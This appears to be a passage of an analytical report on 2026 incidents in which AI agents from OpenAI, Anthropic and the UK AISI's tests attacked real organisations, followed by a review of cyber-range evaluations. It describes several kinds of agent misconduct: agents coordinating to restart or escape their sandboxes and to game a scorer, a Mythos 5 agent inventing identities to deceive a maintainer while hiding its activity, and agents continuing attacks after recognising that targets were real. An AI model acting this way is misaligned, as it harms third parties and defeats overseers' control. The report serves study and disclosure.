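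On 9 July, another volunteer, agent 53927, agreed to test whether it could make its sandbox restart. It announced the experiment and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents became convinced that agent 53927 was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Recruiters could also pressure agents that hesitated. An agent called KAM1196A promised to try shutting down the program it was supposed to attack, then asked to wait two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but METR couldn't confirm that it attempted the shutdown.

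Many of these sacrifices were small. Volunteers often had little budget left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag they were supposed to capture. But when 49903 itself estimated that its planned experiment had at least a 10% chance of spoiling its score, it backed out and removed its program minutes before submitting.

The agents did share freely, however. METR saw only a few explicit trades and didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the board while leaving the work to others. The evidence supports a strong tendency to help when agents had little to lose by it, but is weaker on what an agent would do if it still had a good chance of passing.

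### How sharing changes the odds

A simplified calculation, not based on data from the attack, shows why sharing can matter so much. Suppose an attack has k = 4 steps, n = 20 agents try it, and each agent has a probability q = 0.2 of finding any given step.

If the agents can't communicate, one of them has to find all four steps on its own. Each agent does this with probability q^k, or 0.16%. The chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is 1 − (1 − q^k)^n, or about 3%.

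If the agents share everything, the group needs only one agent to find each step, and different agents can find different steps. The chance that at least one agent finds a given step is 1 − (1 − q)^n, or about 99%. The chance that the group finds all four is (1 − (1 − q)^n)^k, or about 95%. Without sharing, the group would need about 1,900 agents to have the same chance that one of them finds all four steps alone.

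Several assumptions make sharing look more effective than it would be in practice. The most important is that the agents' attempts are independent. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, so 20 of them may be equivalent to far fewer than 20 different attackers. If they were equivalent to only five, the chance of success with sharing would fall to about 20%.

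The calculation also assumes that every agent tries every step, that every shared finding is correct, and that reading messages takes no time. A false report could mislead the whole group. If one step is impossible, sharing doesn't help.

The advantage also shrinks when the steps are easier. If each agent had a 50% chance of finding each step, 20 isolated agents would succeed about 72% of the time. Sharing would raise this to nearly 100%, a much smaller improvement than from 3% to 95%. It shrinks too if agents can keep trying for days, since each is then more likely to find a step by itself.

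As in the sharing case, different agents found different parts of the attack on Hugging Face. Agent 38148C found the first flaw, and JAN183411 found the way to run commands. Nobody has measured how likely either agent was to complete the attack alone, so the calculation can't show how much the board increased the danger.

### Conflicts and wasted effort

The agents' rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another found that a different agent had changed its files despite its request to leave them alone. It had to restore them to keep its next job from running the wrong code, and it suspected that the other agent was either reckless or malicious.

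Agents also spread incorrect information. On 9 July, after several sandboxes had restarted unexpectedly, an agent claimed to have found a regular pattern and told others to prepare for the next restart, but its prediction was wrong. Another agent later predicted a different wave of restarts and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but that wave didn't arrive when expected either. Several agents that were testing programs to observe the scorer accidentally triggered the programs themselves, and had to explain that they hadn't detected the scorer.

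The mistake that wasted the most effort was the belief that a judge would read the agents' transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that within four hours agents had developed their way to calculate the flags. But PHASEONE10841 told PHASEONE[big] in messages that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its flag. PHASEONE[big] then organised hundreds of agents to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't using. Because the agents shared this mistaken belief, they wasted much more work on it than any one of them could have done alone.

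METR says it is hard to tell how much of the agents' coordination helped them and how much was a distraction. But it believes that a single agent, even with a very long run, probably couldn't have matched some of what the agents achieved, and that some experiments required more than one agent.

These two judgements are compatible. The agents were good at building on one another's technical work, such as gaining access to a machine, where they could quickly see whether something had worked. They were much worse at finding out whether a project was worthwhile. The calculated flags were the best example, because an agent that submitted one couldn't come back to tell the others that it had passed.

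A better test would run the same number of agents on the same tasks with and without a board. Without that comparison, METR's evidence shows that agents used one another's discoveries in the attack, but not how far they would have got alone.

### Was the cooperation "emergent"?

OpenAI describes the original collection of notes as an "emergent" message board and the July attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". Human attackers have long pooled stolen passwords and divided intrusions among specialists, and attack frameworks also give agents roles and shared boards. The OpenAI case was unusual because the agents had separate tasks, no developer had designed this board for them, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

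The board and its rules can fairly be called "emergent", because the agents, not OpenAI's staff, developed the mailboxes, code words and signatures as problems arose. The word would be misleading if it implied that the tendency to cooperate had no source in training. OpenAI trained its internal research model to work with other agents through an official tool that lets an agent start several others and exchange information with them. In July, the agents behaved similarly without the tool, and with agents they hadn't started.

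OpenAI also trained the model while agents were already using the repository as an unintended message board. It later reviewed the training records and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels even when the official tool was off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

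This helps to explain why deleting the messages in July had so little effect. Any habits the model had learned in training remained, so an agent didn't need to remember the old board to think of looking for other agents. The agents' excited reactions, including one that wrote "We've found other agents!", suggest that finding one still came as a surprise.

The training may not fully explain the cooperation. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to ask for help, and a shared repository gives it a way to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents also used the board, but they are a poor test of what a model without this training would do, because OpenAI says it trains its frontier models in general to communicate through the official tool. A better test would give the same impossible tasks and shared repository to two versions of a model, one trained to collaborate and one not. METR couldn't run any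 such test on the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

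## Other intrusions by AI developers' own agents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both reported that agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people. OpenAI then searched its older records and found more cases of its own, including a break-in at an Australian government website three weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face.

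In some of these cases the agent apparently believed it was attacking a simulation, and in others it had worked out that the target was real. A properly sealed test would prevent an agent from mistaking a real target for a simulated one. It would be less effective against an agent that knowingly attacks a real company, because such an agent could be dangerous wherever it runs.

### Real companies in simulated tests

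Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, the laboratory that built the simulated office described earlier, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

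The most serious damage came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's programmers to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although it hadn't known the company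 existed when it published the package.

An unreleased research model caused the third incident. It couldn't reach its fictional target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cyber tests the same day and identified all three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and tried to contact the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

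Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This fits how Claude got online, since it used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to get out. It is less convincing for the four Opus runs, which continued after Claude recognised that the company was real. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its commercial models would have blocked all of this behaviour, but it doesn't describe a test of that claim.

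It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, the firm told OpenAI about a similar incident in one of the firm's own tests. OpenAI's models had also been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and a fictional target again had the name of a real domain. It may have been the same exercise as in Anthropic's case. If one supplier's mistake can expose several developers' agents to the internet, counting incidents by developer makes them look more independent than they are.

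Less is known about Google and Meta. A Ukrainian-language news report on the Medicare case says that Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened a month before that, although the report calls Gemini's the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and breaking into real systems. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* lists Meta among the companies that have reported such behaviour but doesn't describe what its agents did.

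### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers an exercise in which it deliberately gave its agents internet access.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It did 122 runs in total, using seven models. The agents could use the internet to download tools. Like OpenAI in its July test, AISI had switched off the classifiers that filter hacking requests, so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

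Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
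| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Most of the activity came from one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it took steps to hide what it was doing. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

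AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the activity had already been going on for three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened. It published its findings on 4 August and says it has found no resulting harm.

The word "unprompted" in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* needs qualification. Nobody prompted the agents to deceive a maintainer, but AISI had told them to solve a hacking challenge and hadn't told them to leave people on the internet alone.

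### Why 8% is not a rate for deployed systems

The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That rate can't be assumed to apply to agents on public sale, because AISI's agents had a difficult hacking task, open internet access and no classifiers, while most customers' agents do other work with classifiers on. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test, but AISI also found the behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

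The share also differed widely between models, so the average depends on how often AISI ran each one. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the other models less often, the average would probably have been higher.

The runs were also not independent, because some agents used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent's actions could therefore make similar actions by later agents more likely, so ten such runs are weaker evidence than ten separate decisions to break the rules.

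Anthropic's review shows that the rate of intrusions depends heavily on the conditions. Agents gained access to real systems in six of its 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. This share isn't directly comparable with AISI's, because AISI also counted failed attempts and most of Anthropic's runs probably never offered the agent a real target. Neither share is a good guide to commercial use, where agents could have a much lower rate and still cause more incidents because they carry out many more tasks.

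### Did the UK agents communicate?

Agents in AISI's test improvised a way to share their work, though on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's agents did. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these.

The case AISI reports is closer to the 19 July incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a stolen key that earlier agents had left behind, than to the coordination on OpenAI's message board. AISI reports no comparable assignments or vetoes.

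AISI doesn't name the model that left the messages, but it was probably Mythos 5, which took nearly all the unsanctioned actions. If so, an Anthropic model independently did something that OpenAI had partly traced to how it trained its own models. That would make it more likely that a hard shared task and a public place to write are enough to start such an exchange, although Anthropic may also have trained its model to work with other agents.

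### The Australian Medicare portal

The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, began with an OpenAI agent that had the task of researching medical spending. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) describes the work as part of an internal test of the model's abilities. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

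The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a portal where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes statistics. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a flaw that let it run instructions on the portal's server without logging in. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

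The damage appears to have been limited. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, taken credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the portal held only aggregate statistics. CNN's description of the case as a hack of Australia's "national healthcare database" is therefore misleading.

Disclosure took much longer than in the UK. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for about 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. The government announced the breach on 24 September.

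OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach, counting both dates in Australian time. TechRadar's figure of 84 days combines the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. About 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, another 29 before it sent the email and another 14 before the announcement. The longest delay was in finding the breach, but the 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about it.

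The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the choice of a public inbox. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The released messages show that officials feared OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Information Age reports that the case has strengthened the government's position in seeking a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

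### US government websites

A day or two before the Medicare breach, agents were searching for school statistics on a US Department of Education website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports finding their traffic in the records of a Portuguese web archive, which the agents had used to send requests. On 17 June the agents made more than 200,000 requests, including a crude, failed attempt to get past the filters on the site's database.

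The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well agents find obscure facts online. The question was which of four states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of racial harassment. An agent could answer it from public data without hacking.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is good but incomplete. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the settings needed to answer the DeepSearchQA question. But anyone can add such a tag to a request, and OpenAI was still investigating the incident in late September. Cable and colleagues notified the department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt, and the department found no effect on its systems.

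OpenAI has accepted responsibility for two other cases. One agent found a developer's credentials online and used them to read data from the Census Bureau. Others took information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it on another website. The information was already public in both cases, and OpenAI said none of the incidents was a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

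That description fits the SEC case better than the Census one. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that OpenAI accepts that the agent should not have used the credentials. An agent that logs in with someone else's credentials has gained access without permission, even if it could have read the same numbers elsewhere. Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* distinguishes between reading public information, using an exposed credential and trying to exploit a weakness. The US cases include all three, so calling them all "hacks" exaggerates some.

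On two days in May and June, unidentified AI agents sent 899 requests to Canada's national archives for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests contained attempted attacks. Cable and colleagues saw similarities to OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. They also found agents using aggressive methods short of hacking on sites across the US federal government and in five states. They found no case in their data where an agent obtained information that wasn't public.

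*OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, by Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations whose websites its models might have affected, and that it expected to need months to finish its review. Earlier that month, outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a disused German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the company admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode. OpenAI had also begun to publish more, and on 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

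### Mistaking a target and knowing better

An agent can be wrong about whether a system is real and about whether it has permission to attack that system. Anthropic's cases show why these two questions need separate answers.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then wrongly persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Later signs that the system was real, such as automated scanners installing the package, didn't change this belief. Mythos 5 had also tried to obtain a phone number and money to open the accounts it needed, which Anthropic thinks would have warned a human participant that this was no longer an exercise. As far as its written reasoning shows, the mistake was sincere, but it was also convenient, because Mythos 5 would have stopped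 before publishing anything if it had treated a doubtful target as real.

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on each time. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, so it may have believed it had permission. That is still a serious error, because a test designer can't give permission to attack someone else's company. Some of the agents at Hugging Face even wrote that the user had not authorised what they were doing.

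The research model that stopped is the best example of the behaviour Anthropic wants, although it had already broken into a company before stopping. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best and cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from three models in three different exercises. AISI's results also don't support the suggestion, since Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, took far more unsanctioned actions than any other model in AISI's test.

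AISI says its analysis gives a mixed picture of whether its agents believed their targets were real. Its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". An agent might invent identities to win over a maintainer whether it took the maintainer for a real person or for a character in the exercise.

The government websites are different because the tasks required real information from the web and involved no fictional ministry that an agent could confuse with Services Australia. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that the agent "did not accept" the refusals. This suggests that the agent had reason to know it was unwelcome, but only its reasoning could show whether it recognised that it was breaking in. For the Education Department, Cable and colleagues had the agents'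 requests but not their reasoning, and they say that the purpose of some requests is unclear.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. Closing the internet connection would also have worked. Neither remedy suits an agent whose job is to search the web, so its developer has to rely on the agent respecting a refusal, or on monitoring that can stop it when it doesn't.

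### The cases side by side

The affected organisations rarely discovered these intrusions. Services Australia missed its breach, as did the two companies that Anthropic reached. The main exception is the open-source maintainer in AISI's test, who was looking at a proposed change that needed approval. The known cases are therefore mostly those that a developer or an outside researcher went looking for, and there are probably others.

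| Case | Agent's task | What went wrong in the set-up | What it reached | Who noticed | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Capture the flag | Unintended internet access; target shared a real company's name | Credentials and several hundred rows of live data | Anthropic's review | 3 days from discovery to contacting victims, 6 to publication |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Capture the flag | Unintended internet access | 15 systems, including a security company's | Anthropic's review | As above |
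| Anthropic, research model | Capture the flag | Unintended internet access | One company's web application | Anthropic's review | As above |
| UK institute, mainly Mythos 5 | Cyber range | Open internet, no classifiers, no live monitoring, some faulty prompts | Real people and an open-source project, which rejected the code | AISI's security monitoring | 7 days from alert to publication |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Research on medical spending | Fewer safeguards than public models | Program files, settings and a file list | OpenAI's review | 83 days from breach to email, 97 to announcement |
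| Probably OpenAI, Education Department | Question about school statistics | Not established | Nothing beyond public data | Outside researchers | 100 days from attempt to notification |
| OpenAI, Census Bureau | Web research | Developer's credentials exposed online | Public data, through a login it had no right to use | OpenAI's review | Public in late September |

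## What controlled tests measure

In July 2026, AISI's agents went after real people during a test of how well the agents could hack. Researchers run such tests because it is hard to judge skill from real intrusions, where targets differ and failed attempts often go unrecorded. A test gives every model the same target and a similar budget. But testers usually leave out anyone who might notice the attack, so a high score can be misleading.

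There are three common kinds of test. In one, an agent tries to find or exploit a single flaw, and in another, it attacks a simulated company network. The third estimates the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need.

### Single flaws

AISI evaluates models on 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

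In a later comparison, Digital Watch gives scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This 2.8-point gap is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so it doesn't establish which model is better.

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, is another test of this kind. Wang and colleagues designed it so that testers can change the target's security defences and measure how much those defences hinder an agent.

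The security laboratory Irregular uses harder targets in its FrontierCyber test. An agent may have to find a new flaw in real software or exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, "elite".

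A single-flaw task at Larkfield Freight would cover only the break-in at the booking site. The agent wouldn't have to find out which internal machine held the customer list, or remember on the second day what it had learned on the first. It could also fail a hundred times without anyone blocking it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons AISI began building its own simulated networks.

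### A simulated company network

The Last Ones, the best known of AISI's cyber ranges, is a simulated corporate network in which the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The harness condenses the agent's record as the attack goes on.

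In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, up from the 2 of 10 that AISI had first reported.

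These ranges resemble a real intrusion much more closely than a test of a single flaw does, but they begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. The Last Ones also has no defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

### What ten attempts can show

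A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if it can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

Three successes in 10 attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If the true rate is 11%, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 44% of the time. If it is 60%, that rises to about 99%.

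The improvement from 3 to 6 out of 10 is uncertain too. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger.

The 83% also depends on the attempts being independent, and one model's attempts against a real company may not be. Suppose a model can always break into three companies out of ten and never into the other seven. Its average success rate is 30%, but the chance that at least one of five attempts on a randomly chosen company succeeds is also only 30%, because at the other seven companies every attempt fails for the same reason. The first failed attempt may also alert the company, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

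### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps. AISI had planted a route for the agent to find in the earlier ranges, but it didn't plant one in Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and didn't find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

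The agents had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
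|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them. The models' approach was also new to AISI. They treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools.

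A misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended. The agents were supposed to break into the company's outer machines first, but they could reach protected internal services from the start, though they had no password. Engadget's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try" is therefore misleading. Like the results from the earlier ranges, this one shows what the models could do from inside the network.

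Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Its software lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. That could matter a good deal when the goal is to steal a credential. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts.

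This last omission also hides a difference between the two successful models. Both scored 100% with no defenders present, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the agent in each hour. A 15.4-hour attack would then escape about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4), and a 42.6-hour attack about 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would escape about 57% of the time.

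In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks the newest models could probably compromise some British organisations on their own.

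AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Ordinary users may soon have similar capabilities, though, because anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's controls. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027.

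### Task length

A range produces a score for one attack. To track progress over time, AISI instead estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need.

AISI assigns each of its narrow tasks a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates how a model's success rate changes with task length and finds the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

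In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute time horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. METR's tests on software tasks suggest a similar doubling time of about four months, which makes it less likely that AISI's trend results only from its choice of tasks.

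By May the method was close to its limit, because a test can't show where a model starts to fail unless some of the tasks are too hard for it. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones. This keeps models comparable over time but understates what the newest ones can do, since they benefit most from larger budgets. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

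Time horizons have the same gaps as the narrow tasks they are based on. Even a 12-hour puzzle has no network to cross and nobody watching. AISI left its cyber ranges out of the calculation because it had only two at the time. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure how long an agent could operate inside Larkfield before something went wrong.

### One agent or several

Cyber ranges such as The Last Ones test one agent at a time, but the frameworks that attackers download divide the work among several. In 2024, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* reported that teams did better than single agents at exploiting flaws they hadn't been told about. It didn't establish how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from extra attempts or a better harness.

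In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) compared five agent designs on 20 small programs, which they built with one flaw each. They used three models and gave every run the same tools and budget. The agents could read the program's source code in half of the 600 runs. A run succeeded only if software confirmed that the exploit worked.

| Design | Suspected flaws it can test | Success rate | Cost per success |
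|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its whole list | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working separately | Three whole lists | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | Two | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| A central planner with specialists | One | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| A planner with a second, parallel branch | Two | 51.7% | $0.155 |

In the best design, three agents worked without communicating, and the harness kept the best result. This design beat a single agent by 20 percentage points when the agents couldn't see the source code, but by only about 7 when they could.

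The central planner probably did worst because David and Gervais let it test only its first guess, while a single agent could try each guess on its list until one succeeded. The experiment is therefore better evidence against committing to one idea early than against planners in general. The programs also had at most 44 lines of code, so a team had little work to divide.

Repeated attempts were not independent. If one agent succeeds 50.8% of the time, three independent agents should succeed at least once about 88% of the time. The actual figure was 64.2%, because agents tended to fail on the same difficult programs.

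In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues found that adding an evaluator and a planner made an agent more reliable but did not increase the number of challenges it could solve. They ran three designs on 30 website challenges, with three runs per challenge, using OpenAI's GPT-5. The first design had a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could reject the agent's proposed actions, and the third also had a planner. Each design solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once, but the first succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, the second in 50 and the third in 53.

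The team also cost less, at $0.59 per challenge compared with $0.90 for the single agent, because it wasted fewer steps on irrelevant ideas, but it took almost three times as long. Changing the model mattered much more than adding roles. A single agent using the older GPT-4.1 solved only 9 challenges.

Bouchari and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, which solved 19 challenges as well. Claude Code had one attempt at each challenge, whereas the other designs had three, so its score understates how well it did compared with them. The full team solved fewer than 18 on an average single pass.

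*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 13 open-source attack frameworks with the same model. Three single-agent designs ranked in the top six on easy and medium tasks. Two commercial programming agents with short instructions beat most of the specialised frameworks. Removing many of CyberStrikeAI's tools made little difference to its score; it is one of the frameworks that attackers have used.

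Teams had a clearer advantage on hard tasks, where dividing the record among agents left each with less text to process. Still, only about 17% of attempts to combine several flaws completed the whole chain. Eight of the 13 frameworks invented a flag at least once, the same kind of false success that Claude reported to GTG-1002's operators.

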